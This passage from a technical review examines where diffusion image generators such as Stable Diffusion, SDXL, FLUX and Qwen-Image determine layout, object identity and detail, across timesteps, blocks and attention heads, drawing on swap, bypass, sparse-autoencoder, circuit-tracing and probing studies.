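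Schaerf and colleagues swapped the skip connections of Stable Diffusion as before, but only during part of the run. They found that the first 150 of 1,000 timesteps had little impact on the final picture and that the last 150 only refined it. The run that supplied the skip connections in the first half of the remaining timesteps determined the content of the foreground, and the run that supplied them in the second half determined the background. The small impact of the first 150 timesteps seems to conflict with the finding that the layout is partly readable at the first step.

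The conflict disappears because the denoiser keeps none of its activations from one step to the next. Only the noisy image carries over, and each step starts again from that image, the prompt and the timestep.

Suppose the starting noise is slightly brighter on the left, and with the prompt "a white dog" this leads to a dog on the left. A researcher can read the dog's position from the activations at the first step, but that step does not decide it. Overwriting those activations hardly changes the noisy image, because a single step removes so little noise. The bright patch is still there at the second step, and the denoiser places the dog on the left again. The two runs in the swaps also shared their starting noise, so swapping could not reveal any part of the layout that the noise had determined.

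Later in sampling, the layout is easy to detect but hard to change. By the midpoint, the noisy image shows where the objects are, and the denoiser receives that information at every step, even if an experimenter alters one layer. An attribute can therefore be detectable at every timestep but changeable at only some of them.

The timings are also compatible, because the early stage in the experiments of Tinaz and colleagues covers the first 400 of 1,000 timesteps, and most of its effect could come after the first 150. Editing during shorter periods would test this.

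Studies still disagree about which part of the run determines the background. Schaerf and colleagues altered the skip connections and found that the second half does. In another experiment, adding "yarn" to the prompt changed the background within the first 200 steps. Both teams judged the results by eye, and "background" may refer to the arrangement of the scene in one study and its content in the other.

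### Whether the features themselves persist

If the model used one code for the picture throughout a run, the same features should be active at early and late steps. Surkov and colleagues trained dictionaries on SDXL Turbo's one-step mode. Those dictionaries also explained a large share of the variance at every step of its four-step mode and of a 20-step run of ordinary SDXL. The set of active features settled quickly and then changed little from one step to the next.

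Similarity between neighbouring steps is weak evidence by itself, because the noisy image hardly changes between them and small differences can add up. If neighbouring steps had a cosine similarity of 0.98 and each change were unrelated to the others, the first and last of 50 steps would have a similarity of only about 0.37. The transfer of the dictionaries is stronger evidence, because their training did not encourage features to work at other timesteps.

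However, the same features have different effects at different timesteps. Surkov and colleagues turned features on for five steps at a time in a 25-step run of SDXL. Features in up.0.1, the block associated with colour and texture, began to take effect later than those in down.2.1, the block associated with composition. The researchers point out that in one-step generation, composition comes before style across the layers instead of across the timesteps. A denoiser can evidently follow that order within a single pass, although Turbo learned to do so by imitating a model that takes many steps.

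In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) compared the residual updates at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 over a 50-step run. The updates fell into a first period of roughly 10 to 15 steps and a much longer second period in which the activations differed mainly in scale. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found something similar in their small model, where adding noise to a picture mostly changed the length of the bottleneck's vector rather than its direction.

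This is good evidence that the bottleneck's representation of a picture is stable for most of the run. But the stable period begins about when the layout becomes hard to change, so the stability may just reflect an input that has stopped changing much.

### One dictionary for four blocks and fifty steps

SharedSAE, which Lei and Yao released in October 2026, covers all 50 steps of SDXL's run and four of its blocks. It left 40.0% of the variance unexplained on average, compared with 49.2% for separate dictionaries for each block. It also used fewer weights, 28.1 million compared with 104.9 million.

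These figures do not show that sharing makes a dictionary better, because the dictionaries reconstructed different activations. The separate ones, from Surkov and colleagues, reconstructed activations from one-step generation, while SharedSAE reconstructed those from a 50-step run. In Surkov and colleagues' tests, even dictionaries limited to ten features per position did better than 49.2% in every block. A fair comparison would train separate dictionaries on the same 50 steps.

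A low error would not prove that features are shared, either. Combining a dictionary of 5,120 features for the early steps with another of 5,120 for the late steps would produce one of 10,240 features, the size of SharedSAE, that works at every step even if no feature is active in both periods. Determining whether features are shared requires checking which ones are active at each step.

Lei and Yao took the five features most associated with a concept at the first step and measured how much they overlapped with the top five at later steps. The average overlap fell from 0.746 to 0.485 over the run in down.2.1, and also fell in the other three blocks. The model therefore keeps some of a concept's main features and replaces others.

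As down.2.1's share of the activity fell over the run, the shares of mid.0 and up.0.1 rose. Shares can be misleading, because a fall in one block's activity raises the other blocks' shares even if their activity stays the same. If activity in down.2.1 drops from 6 units to 3 while the other blocks stay at 4 in total, their combined share rises from 40% to 57%. However, Lei and Yao show individual features in up.0.1 becoming active later in the run for trains, benches, horses and aeroplanes, which suggests that part of the shift is real.

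Experiments in removing objects fit the idea that layout settles early. Suppressing the features for a horse often produced a picture of something else, such as a person, with the horse's position and outline.

Style was hard to isolate. The features for a cyberpunk look were scattered over signs, roads, buildings and the distant street. Part of the difficulty comes from Lei and Yao's method, which discards any feature that is active too often so that generic features don't dominate the results. This filter can also remove the widespread features that a style depends on.

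### What the training builds in

Some of the sharing in SharedSAE comes from its design. Before selecting the active features, the network computes

$$u = E\big(A_b(\tilde x) - \beta_x\big) + \beta_z + \phi_t(t) + \phi_{b,t}(b,t)$$

The input $\tilde x$ is a block's residual update after rescaling. $A_b$ is a small correction specific to block $b$, $E$ is the shared encoder, and $\beta_x$ and $\beta_z$ are learned constants. The two $\phi$ terms raise or lower each feature's activity according to the timestep and the block. Training then adds the penalty for differences between blocks:

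$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal B|-1}\sum_{b\neq \text{mid}} \lVert \bar z_b - \bar z_{\text{mid}}\rVert^2$$

Here $\bar z_b$ is the average feature activity in block $b$, and $\mathcal B$ is the set of four blocks. The penalty is lower when the other three blocks use the same features as the middle block, so some of the match between blocks may come from training.

The penalty does not compare timesteps, so it does not directly create overlap over time. The timestep terms can affect that overlap because they make some features more active at certain times, whatever the image contains. The network uses the same vectors to turn features back into activations for all blocks and timesteps, so a feature that is active both early and late represents the same direction, apart from each block's overall scale.

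When Lei and Yao retrained the model without the block corrections, the number of effectively independent directions in the dictionary fell from 433 to 187. When they retrained it without the timestep terms, the features selected for a concept overlapped slightly less between different parts of the run (0.720 instead of 0.735). Neither test removed the alignment penalty, which matters most for the claim that blocks share features.

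Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, offer a cleaner test of the timestep terms. They trained one dictionary for each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer, and used it at all timesteps. TIDE first rescales and shifts the activations by amounts that depend on the timestep:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,\big(1+\text{scale}(t)\big) + \text{shift}(t)$$

On new pictures, this reduced the average squared error from 0.0126 to 0.0102, but the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed activations rose only from 0.962 to 0.964. A plain dictionary with no information about the timestep therefore captures the direction of the activations almost as well. The objection about joined lists applies here too, since a large dictionary has room for separate early and late features. TIDE (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) also has a temporal term in its training loss, which may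 encourage some consistency over time. Because every layer has its own dictionary, TIDE provides no evidence about sharing between layers.

### Features that describe a whole run

Yeung and colleagues made each feature describe a complete run instead of a single step. They recorded the bottleneck's updates at six evenly spaced steps. A dictionary trained directly on these sequences would use many of its features to describe the same content again and again. To avoid this, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts each set of activations from the previous one, and kept only the error:

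$$r_i = \bar a_i - \big(W_i\,\bar a_{i-1} + b_i\big)$$

The vector $\bar a_i$ contains the standardised activations at the $i$th recorded step, and $W_i$ and $b_i$ are fitted. The dictionary then describes the first set of activations together with the five errors.

The linear formula explained 67% of the variance after the first recorded step. Predicting no change explained 57%, so most of the predictable content stayed the same. About a third of the variance in each set was new, or at least not linearly predictable.

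Most features in this dictionary act at a particular moment. For 64% of them, at least three-fifths of the unpredicted change came in one of the five intervals between recorded steps, compared with 4% in a dictionary trained on the raw sequences. The method encourages this result because anything that persists counts only when it first appears. When Yeung and colleagues measured differences between steps instead of prediction errors, the gap narrowed to 59% versus 37%.

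A test with a known answer supports their interpretation. The researchers switched the prompt, for example from "cat" to "tiger", at one of four points during generation, then used the five features that changed most to work out when the switch had happened. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 25%, no better than guessing, when they used the dictionary trained on raw sequences.

The type of dictionary also affects what it can show about time. When a simple classifier used all the features to identify the time of the switch, separate dictionaries for each timestep did best, at 63%, followed by the run-based dictionary at 45% and an ordinary shared one at 35%. Separate dictionaries have an advantage because each feature belongs to one timestep, so its activity identifies that timestep. However, they can't show whether a feature persists, and a run-based dictionary trained on errors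 makes lasting content look like a single event. Since each type is biased towards a different answer, finding out whether features stay the same requires comparing several types.

### Shared features and compact codes

A representation might still not be compact even if every feature were shared. SharedSAE uses up to 20 features at each grid position. For a 1024×1024 picture, each of the four blocks has a 32×32 grid, so a 50-step run involves up to 20 × 1,024 × 4 × 50 coefficients, or about four million. Many of them probably repeat the same information, but we can't tell how many just from the fact that the dictionary is shared.

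Features may also recur across timesteps simply because the denoiser applies the same weights at every step to an image that changes slowly. This recurrence is equally compatible with a compact representation and with content that is spread over many layers and recomputed at every step.

Kwon and colleagues used a single smile vector at many timesteps, which is closer to what a compact representation requires, but the vector specifies only one attribute. To extend the test to a whole picture, researchers could record one block's features at one step, impose them at all later steps of a run with different starting noise, and measure how much of the original picture reappears. Repeating this with features from different steps would show when, if ever, a single set of features is enough to specify the picture.

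## Whether diffusion transformers divide the work in the same way

A U-Net's layers have to divide the work to some extent because its grid size changes and it has skip connections. The main diffusion transformers have neither, so if their blocks still take on different roles, changes in grid size can't be the reason.

Transformers also need different tests, because copying a block's whole output from another run also copies what earlier blocks computed at that step. Researchers have instead studied what each block adds, single attention heads, and learned features. They find that roles depend on depth, but the depth at which each role appears differs between models.

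### Bypassing one block at a time

FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, has 57 blocks, numbered 0 to 56. The first 19 are double-stream blocks, which use separate weights for text and image tokens. The other 38 are single-stream blocks, which use the same weights for both. In every block, attention runs over text and image tokens together. The model is trained with flow matching to predict the direction between image and noise instead of the noise alone, but it still generates images by repeated denoising.

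Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Flow*, measured how much each block matters. They generated 64 pictures, then generated them again with one block bypassed, so that its input went straight to the next block. They repeated this for all 57 blocks and compared the pictures using DINOv2, a network that turns images into vectors that reflect their content. The "vitality" of block $\ell$ is

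$$\text{vitality}(\ell) = 1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s,p} d\big(M_{\text{full}}(s,p),\,M_{-\ell}(s,p)\big)$$

Here $M_{\text{full}}$ is the complete model, $M_{-\ell}$ is the model without block $\ell$, and $d$ is the similarity of their pictures for the same noise $s$ and prompt $p$. The number of pictures, $k$, is 64. These are some of the effects:

| Block bypassed | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing but noise |
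| 5 | Minor changes |
| 18 | Different overall structure and identity |
| 52 | Minor changes |
| 56 | Different texture and fine detail |

Avrahami and colleagues counted ten blocks as vital: 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56. They conclude that the influential blocks are spread across the transformer and that a block's vitality has no simple relationship with its depth.

Supplementary results from Avrahami and colleagues suggest a more regular pattern. When they repeated the ranking with three other similarity measures, eight of the ten vital blocks were the same under all four. These eight are the first three blocks, the last two double-stream blocks, and three of the last four blocks. The other two, blocks 25 and 28, gave way to blocks near the start under two of the measures. None of the 24 blocks from 29 to 52 is vital by any measure.

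In Stable Diffusion 3, the same test picked out blocks 0, 7, 8 and 9 of 24. In both models, an important group lies about a third of the way through. The change from double-stream to single-stream blocks might explain why blocks 17 and 18 matter, but it cannot explain the group in Stable Diffusion 3, which has only double-stream blocks.

Like any test of single layers, a bypass test can miss blocks that compensate for one another. The 24 blocks in FLUX that each have little effect when bypassed might be indispensable as a group. A large effect can also be uninformative. Bypassing block 0 gives the later blocks input unlike anything in training, so the resulting noise does not show that block 0 represents the picture's content.

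An editing experiment gives better evidence about content. Avrahami and colleagues generated a source picture and an edited version in parallel, and replaced the keys and values of the edited picture's image tokens with those of the source. Making this replacement only in the vital blocks kept the original person or animal while letting the new prompt change details such as a pose or a hat. Making it in every block mostly copied the source, and the new prompt had little effect. Making it only in the other 47 blocks preserved much less of the original.

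Dropping a fifth of the vital blocks barely affected the edits, but dropping more began to change identities and backgrounds. A picture's identity therefore seems to depend on several blocks together, which fits a distributed representation better than a compact one.

Schaerf's swaps in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux revealed no layers specific to surface detail. This may still be compatible with block 56's effect on texture, because the two tests measure different things. The final blocks may be necessary for good texture but unable to transfer it from another picture.

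A difference like the one between blocks 18 and 56 also appears in models that turn an image into a 3D shape. *Vitality-Aware Compression for Efficient Image-to-Shape Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that skipping vital double-stream blocks distorts the geometry, for example by rotating the object, while skipping vital single-stream blocks damages finer detail.

In *DiFuse*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the bypass test to shortlist layers of an image generator whose features might help a connected model answer questions about pictures. Features from layer 18 raised the connected model's average score on four spatial reasoning tests to 73.7, compared with 71.9 for the same model fine-tuned without them. The layer evidently carries usable information about layout, though the gain doesn't show that it carries all of it.

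### Where words meet regions

*Seg4Diff* (2025) studies how Stable Diffusion 3 connects words in the prompt to places in the picture. In the 9th block, the text tokens' value vectors were unusually long compared with those of the image tokens, so text could contribute more to that block's output. The block's query and key vectors also grouped image positions by content, whereas those in some other blocks mainly reflected position.

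To test whether such blocks affect the picture, the researchers blurred one block's attention from image to text and regenerated the picture. In a picture of a red car beside a blue house, blurring would spread the influence of "red" beyond the car. Blurring certain blocks damaged the structure and produced pictures that didn't match their prompts, while blurring others changed little. The sensitive blocks were those where the text and image features were already well aligned.

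The researchers then used the damage to improve pictures. If $\hat\epsilon$ is the usual estimate and $\hat\epsilon_{\text{blur}}$ is the estimate with one block blurred, the improved estimate is

$$\tilde\epsilon = \hat\epsilon + s\,(\hat\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_{\text{blur}})$$

This pushes the picture away from what the blurred model would produce, and $s$ controls how far. Changing only one block's attention noticeably improved the pictures. Both results are based on example pictures, but together they suggest that these blocks influence how the text shapes the image.

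The researchers measured this role more precisely with a segmentation test. They added noise to photographs, gave the model the names of the objects in them, and assigned each position to the name that received the most attention there. The middle blocks produced the most accurate regions, and the 9th block was the best. Its regions had an average intersection over union of 89.2% with the correct ones on a standard set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, and 34.2% on a set with a much wider range of objects and scenery.

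The model didn't have to identify which objects were present, and the noisy photographs already contained their layout. The test therefore shows that the 9th block matches words to visible regions, but not where in the model the layout is determined. Still, Avrahami and colleagues used a different method and found blocks 7, 8 and 9 vital. The 9th block falls in that range whether the numbering starts at zero or one.

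*Seg4Diff* also reports results for an empty prompt, where the text input consisted only of padding tokens. Individual padding tokens still matched coherent regions of the picture, and different ones specialised in different objects or parts. The usual account of prompting does not easily explain this, because padding tokens only fill unused places and have no meaning of their own.

### Three groups of blocks

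In *LayerSync*, Haghighi, van Delft and colleagues (2025) studied SiT-XL/2, a 28-block transformer that closely follows the DiT design and was trained on ImageNet with class labels rather than prompts. They correlated each block's activations with those of every other block and found three groups of blocks. They describe the first group as processing local features, the middle group as capturing global features, and the last as converting the result back into a compressed image.

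The correlations show where the activations change, but not what each group does. To investigate that, Haghighi and colleagues used linear probes to predict an image's class and outline its objects. They also measured whether each block and DINOv2 represent the same images as similar. On these tests, the features became more informative with depth, up to a peak before the final blocks.

*FocusDiT* (2026) found a similar pattern after training a transformer to select the most important image tokens in each block. Shallow and deep blocks selected edges and textures, while middle blocks separated faces, clothing and background more clearly. An unmodified transformer may not show the same pattern, because this one was trained to make the selection.

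This order resembles that of a U-Net, with fine detail at both ends and broader content between them, but in a diffusion transformer the grid never changes size. A simple explanation is that the input and output are both image patches, so the first blocks have to interpret local detail and the last have to produce it. The blocks between them are freer to represent objects and scenes.

The pattern is only approximate. Avrahami and colleagues stress that transformers lack the U-Net's clear progression from fine to coarse and back. *FreeFlux* altered the position information in FLUX's attention layers and found that a layer's reliance on position or content does not simply follow its depth.

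Haghighi and colleagues then showed that training can change the roles. They added a term to the training loss that makes an early block's features more like those of a chosen later block:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{velocity}} - \lambda\,\mathbb E\left[\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N \text{sim}\big(f^{k}(x)_n,\; f^{k'}(x)_n\big)\right]$$

The first term is the usual flow-matching loss. The second is the average cosine similarity between blocks $k$ and $k'$ over the $N$ image tokens, weighted by $\lambda$. This term adjusts only the earlier block, $k$, towards the deeper block, $k'$.

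After 80 passes through the training data, the FID was 11.24 with the extra term and 17.97 without it. After 800 passes, it was 6.87 and 8.99. Making early blocks more like deep blocks therefore improved the results, which suggests that early blocks don't have to specialise in local features for the model to work well. The boundary between the first two groups seems flexible. The roles of the blocks at the very ends may be less flexible, because the recommended settings leave out the very first blocks and never use the last fifth as the target.

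### Attention heads and the identity of an object

The attention layer inside a block has several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the heads of Qwen-Image, a text-to-image transformer with 60 blocks of 24 heads each, 1,440 in total.

Its text encoder is a language model that also processes images, and it wraps each prompt in the format of a chat message. Five of the tokens that reach the denoiser come from this wrapping, such as the marker that ends the user's message. These template tokens are the same for every prompt. Replacing them with an average from 100 other prompts usually left the picture almost unchanged, so they contain very little information about the prompt when they leave the text encoder.

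The five template tokens become important inside the denoiser. On a set of 553 short prompts, they received 76% of the image tokens' attention to text. On much longer prompts their share fell to 29%, but each template token still received about seven times as much attention as a prompt token.

Attention alone doesn't show influence, so Li and colleagues ran the model with the prompts "An apple" and "A banana" and copied queries, keys and values from the banana run into the apple run, a few heads at a time. When they began with the heads that attended most to the prompt, the picture drifted towards a portrait of a person, which the model also produces when the prompt is empty, rather than towards a banana. When they began with the heads that attended least to the prompt, copying about 18% of the heads was enough to produce a banana.

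They then looked at where the first 270 or so of those low-attention heads were, and swapped each group separately:

| Blocks | Heads | Share of all heads in these blocks | Effect of swapping this group alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 89 | 37% | The object changes cleanly, in both directions |
| 11–50 | 96 | 10% | Almost none |
| 51–60 | 85 | 35% | The object changes, with some distortion |

Li and colleagues conclude that the early blocks determine the object's identity, the middle blocks carry it forward, and the late blocks refine it. The result for the early blocks supports this well, but the results for the middle and late blocks are less clear. Swapping the late heads' activations alone can change the object, which is more than refinement. But those activations come from a run that has already formed a banana, so the swap can carry over what earlier blocks computed, as in causal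 tracing on U-Nets.

The middle group's heads are also more spread out, so swapping them replaces only two or three of the 24 heads in each block, compared with about nine at either end. The remaining 21 or 22 heads still process an apple and could undo the change. Swapping nine heads per block in ten adjacent middle blocks would be a fairer comparison.

The ranking orders heads by how little they attend to the prompt, not by their measured effect, so some of the 270 may contribute nothing to the object's identity. The experiment also used a single denoising step, with a version of the model trained to work in two steps, so it shows how the work is divided across depth within that step but not across a full run.

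Li and colleagues next traced how the object reaches the template tokens. Preventing these tokens from attending to the prompt hardly affected the apple, but preventing them from attending to the image in the first two blocks destroyed it. The researchers infer that the prompt affects the image tokens in the first block, the template tokens pick up the object from the image tokens in the second, and deeper blocks draw on the template tokens.

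The nearest thing to a compact store in these studies is a set of five template tokens, outside the image grid, that help to hold the object's identity. But when Li and colleagues replaced only these tokens' queries, keys and values with those from the banana run, the apple soon disappeared and no banana appeared, even when they made the replacement in all 60 blocks. They conclude that the image tokens also carry part of the identity.

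Pruning heads during the last 80% of the run showed which ones the model needs. Li and colleagues removed 288 heads, or a fifth of the total, and measured how often the pictures contained what the prompt asked for:

| Heads removed | Correct pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1% |
| Those that attend most to the prompt | 75.5% |
| Those that attend most to the template tokens | 69.6% |
| Random | 51.3% |

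Removing the heads that attend to the template tokens does more damage than removing those that attend to the prompt, as expected if the proposed route is correct. Removing heads at random does far more damage than either, so many of the most important heads must belong to neither group. They probably include heads that connect image tokens to one another. Removing even a small fraction of those broke the picture into unrelated patches.

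The head-swapping results also held in two other models, FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 use text encoders without a chat format, so they have no template tokens. The padding tokens in Stable Diffusion 3 might act like template tokens, since they too match regions of the picture despite having no meaning of their own, but neither study tested this.

### Following features from block to block

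Bypassing blocks and swapping heads show which parts matter, but not what one part passes to the next. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) used circuit tracing, a method from language model research, to track this in FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX.1 that needs only four steps.

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in the network. Circuit tracing instead uses transcoders, which predict the output of a block's small per-token network (the MLP) from its input, by way of a few active features. A transcoder thus describes what the MLP does to its input, and lets a researcher connect the features of one block to those of another. Mazur and colleagues trained separate transcoders for text and image tokens in blocks 0 to 15, and traced one feature at a time:

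1. Run the model on a prompt and save its attention weights and other values.
2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder, and add back the transcoder's error so that the output stays the same.
3. Hold the attention weights and the set of active features fixed. What remains is linear, so one can split the input to the chosen feature into exact contributions from earlier ones.

The result is a sum:

$$h^* = b + \sum_j z_j w_j + \text{errors} + \text{inputs}$$

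The number $h^*$ determines how active the chosen feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Each earlier feature $j$ contributes its activation $z_j$ times a weight $w_j$, which combines all the fixed paths from feature $j$ to the chosen feature. A feature for cat's eyes might receive +2 from a text feature for "cat", +0.5 from an image feature for fur, and −1 from a text feature for "dog". Repeating the calculation for the most important earlier features builds a graph of how the chosen feature arises.

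Mazur and colleagues built such graphs for 20 image features at each of the four steps. Sources among the text tokens accounted for 89.9% of the total attribution at the first step but only 5.4% at the last. In FLUX.1-dev, the image tokens' share rose from 22.1% to 93.9%. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, it rose from 8.5% to 63.9%, so text remained important for longer.

Suppressing text features for a cat during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, but suppressing them during the last two never did, which confirmed the timing. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same shift in FLUX.1's attention maps, where text dominates for about three steps before image tokens attend mainly to one another.

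U-Nets also determine a picture's content early, so this division over time does not seem to depend on the architecture. One would expect it from the task, because the image starts as noise and only the prompt specifies the content. Later, the objects are visible in the unfinished picture.

The graphs are most useful for finding combinations of features. For a baseball bat, Mazur and colleagues identified "concept" features that respond to the words "baseball bat" and "context" features that respond to related words, such as "glove" and "batter". They suppressed each set in 48 pictures:

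| Features suppressed | Shape remains but no longer looks like a bat | Object replaced or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 27.1% | 45.8% |
| Context | 87.5% | 6.3% |

Suppressing both sets of features left a recognisable object in only 2.1% of the pictures. The two sets seem to contribute different parts of the object, and they come from several blocks between 5 and 11. Activity on the words "baseball bat" would have revealed only the concept features.

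The advantage over simpler methods is modest in some cases. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red together with three others to overcome the model's tendency to draw certain objects in red. When they chose those three from the graph, 82.1% of pictures had the requested colour, compared with 76.7% when they chose features that tend to be active at the same time as the red feature. This difference was not statistically significant. Choosing from the graph did destroy the object less often, in 13.8% of pictures compared with 21.7%.

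Circuit tracing also covers only 16 of the 57 blocks, including just the first three of the ten that Avrahami and colleagues found vital in FLUX.1-dev. It leaves out the blocks whose removal changed overall structure and fine texture. Because it holds the attention weights fixed, a graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why the model attends where it does.

The account is incomplete even within those 16 blocks. For image features, the known sources in a simplified graph account for 46% of the total and errors for 30%. Each graph also explains only one feature at one position and step, so even a perfect set of graphs would not by itself identify a small set of activations that determines the picture.

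### Whether deep self-attention replaces the bottleneck

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* that transformers do have a counterpart to h-space. They propose that self-attention layers in the middle and later parts of the network contain the picture's meaning with much of the noise removed, as a U-Net's bottleneck does. This is plausible, since Haghighi and colleagues also found the most informative features before the final blocks.

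The mathematical argument starts with tokens that each contain a signal and independent noise, $x_j = s_j + \varepsilon_j$. Attention returns a weighted average, $y=\sum_j w_j x_j$. If the noise in each token has standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the average has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

With four tokens and equal weights, the square root is $\sqrt{4/16} = 0.5$, so the noise halves. But averaging also removes the layout from the signal, turning the four-pixel image (8, 6, 3, 3) into (5, 5, 5, 5). Attention that averaged only the two pixels with a value of 3 would reduce the noise and preserve the signal. A trained network may well do this, but the proposition doesn't show that it does, because it describes only the noise.

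The result also does not extend automatically to a stack of layers. After the equal average, all four tokens contain the same noise, so averaging them again removes none of it. A second proposition, about the convolutions in a U-Net's encoder, has a similar gap, because a filter with small weights shrinks the noise but can shrink the picture just as much.

The propositions therefore show that noise can decrease, not that any layer holds a sufficient code. A plain transformer also lacks a U-Net's skip connections, which weakens the analogy between them. Skip connections carry the noise past a U-Net's bottleneck, so the bottleneck can discard it. In a plain transformer, the information that the final tokens need to estimate the noise has to pass through every block. One attention layer's output can look clean, but the tokens it is added to still have to carry the noise.

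Lim and colleagues also offer experimental evidence. In PixArt-Σ and Hunyuan-DiT, maps of the self-attention output look noisy in the first layer, cleaner towards the middle, and sharper three-quarters of the way through. They then tested a method called DUNE, which detects sudden changes in a layer's activations during the first 40% of the run and damps them. In PixArt-Σ, they varied the layer:

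| Layer where DUNE acts | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.75 |
| 1 of 28 | 31.65 |
| 7 of 28 | 30.14 |
| 14 of 28 | 28.95 |
| 21 of 28 | 27.80 |
| 28 of 28 | 32.68 |

Damping unusual values improved on the original model only at layer 21. That layer may be a good place to correct errors, but the effect of damping is weak evidence of how much of the picture a layer contains. Lim and colleagues claim only that layer 21 is a stable place to intervene, where meaning is "more integrated" and noise is weaker. They don't assume that the two architectures divide the rest of the work in the same way.

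Their results also raise doubts about the U-Net side of the comparison. In SDXL, they applied the same damping to randomly chosen values in the bottleneck during the early part of the run. Even damping half of the values left the pictures' content largely the same and raised the FID only from 18.86 to 20.59, which fits the middle block's weak effect in SDXL Turbo. Layers that act as the bottleneck in a large text-to-image model may therefore not hold much of the picture.

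## What reading content out of the layers can and cannot show

Most of the experiments so far altered part of a denoiser and looked at the effect on the picture. Many other studies only read the activations. Researchers train probes on labelled photographs, one for each combination of layer and noise level. One combination usually works best, but this does not necessarily mean that the model keeps the content of a picture there, because the best combination changes with the labels and the classifier and often falls at a point where the picture is nearly finished.

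### Where breeds and objects are easiest to read

*Revelio* compares layers in detail. The researchers mainly used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt. They compressed real photographs, added noise, and recorded the activations of the bottleneck and the decoder blocks. They left out the encoder because its output reaches the decoder through the skip connections.

They trained classifiers on three collections of photographs, showing pet breeds, aircraft models, and everyday objects such as elephants and sailing ships. These are the accuracies at timestep 25 of 1,000, where the pictures contain very little noise:

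| Layer | Pet breeds | Aircraft | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 70.0% | 51.8% | 87.6% |
| Decoder block 0 | 73.3% | 50.5% | 86.5% |
| Decoder block 1 | 88.6% | 65.1% | 87.7% |
| Decoder block 2 | 81.6% | 50.3% | 81.1% |

Decoder block 1 is much better than the bottleneck for distinguishing breeds and aircraft, but only slightly better for everyday objects. The researchers suggest that a rough shape is enough to tell an elephant from a ship, while breeds differ in finer details.

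They also averaged each layer's activations over the grid and trained sparse autoencoders on the results for the pets, the everyday objects and ImageNet. For the pets, bottleneck features grouped animals by pose or setting, such as dogs in profile, while block 1 features picked out breeds, such as Persian cats. The everyday objects showed the reverse pattern, with bottleneck features for elephants and ships and block 1 features for sketches and white backgrounds.

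To measure whether a feature responds to one category, the researchers took the ten pictures that most activated it and calculated the standard deviation of their label numbers. A low value is supposed to mean that it does. Block 1 had the lowest value on pets (8.6, compared with 9.5 for the bottleneck), but the bottleneck's values were much lower on everyday objects (9.4 against 21.3) and on ImageNet (25.4 against 34.3).

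This measure treats label numbers as quantities, which they aren't. A feature that responds equally to breeds 1 and 2 gets a much better score than one that responds equally to breeds 1 and 37, though both mix two breeds. With 37 breeds, ten labels drawn at random would have a standard deviation of about 10, so even the best score for pets is only a little better than chance.

For everyday objects, the classifiers also show a near tie where the autoencoders show a large lead for the bottleneck. This may be because the autoencoder method averages over grid positions, merging 1,024 of them into one vector in block 1 but only 64 in the bottleneck, while the classifier receives the whole grid.

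The best noise level also depends on the categories. Breeds and aircraft were easiest to read at timestep 25 and everyday objects at timestep 200, although the differences in block 1 were only one or two percentage points. *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026) likewise reports that kinds of plankton are easiest to identify at low noise.

In DiT, a diffusion transformer, the middle of the network worked best. Block 14 reached 88.6% on pets, the same as block 1 of Stable Diffusion. This fits the probing results for SiT.

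The prompt had a surprisingly large effect on the bottleneck's accuracy. When the researchers used CLIP to guess the breed and added that guess to the prompt, the bottleneck's accuracy on pets at timestep 25 rose from 70.0% to 85.3%, while block 1's rose only from 88.6% to 90.7%. Much of what a classifier reads from the bottleneck can therefore come from the text instead of the picture.

### The best noise level depends on the task and the probe

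Yang and Wang (2023), in *Diffusion Model as Representation Learner*, found that no single timestep suits every task. The activations separated the classes most clearly around timestep 300 in a model trained on handwritten digits, and around timestep 100 in a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

They then used a diffusion model's activations to help train a separate image classifier. A small network learned to choose a timestep for each picture, mostly between 0 and 200. This worked better than using any single timestep for all pictures. Choosing timesteps at random, or always using a very noisy one, gave worse results than training without the diffusion model.

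The best noise level and layer for reading content also depend on the type of probe. In *Gen4U*, King, Mahendran and colleagues (2026) tried two probes on Veo 3, Google's video diffusion model. A linear probe that averaged over the whole video worked best at about 60% noise and 70% of the way through the network. An attention probe, which can concentrate on particular positions, worked best at about 30% noise and slightly deeper in the network.

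King and colleagues suggest that at low noise the meaning is still present but scattered over many positions, so averaging loses it. The attention probe had six times as many weights as the linear probe, but that alone doesn't explain its advantage, because at 90% noise it did little better in the earlier layers. Researchers using only the linear probe could have concluded that the model discards meaning as the noise falls.

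### Why accuracy peaks at an intermediate noise level

In *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to explain why accuracy first rises and then falls as noise increases. These are some of their linear probing results for CIFAR-10 and for TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
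|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 93.7% | 32.2% |
| 0.060 | 95.2% | 43.1% |
| 0.140 | 94.1% | 53.6% |
| 0.585 | 85.3% | 42.1% |
| 1.923 | 56.2% | 15.1% |

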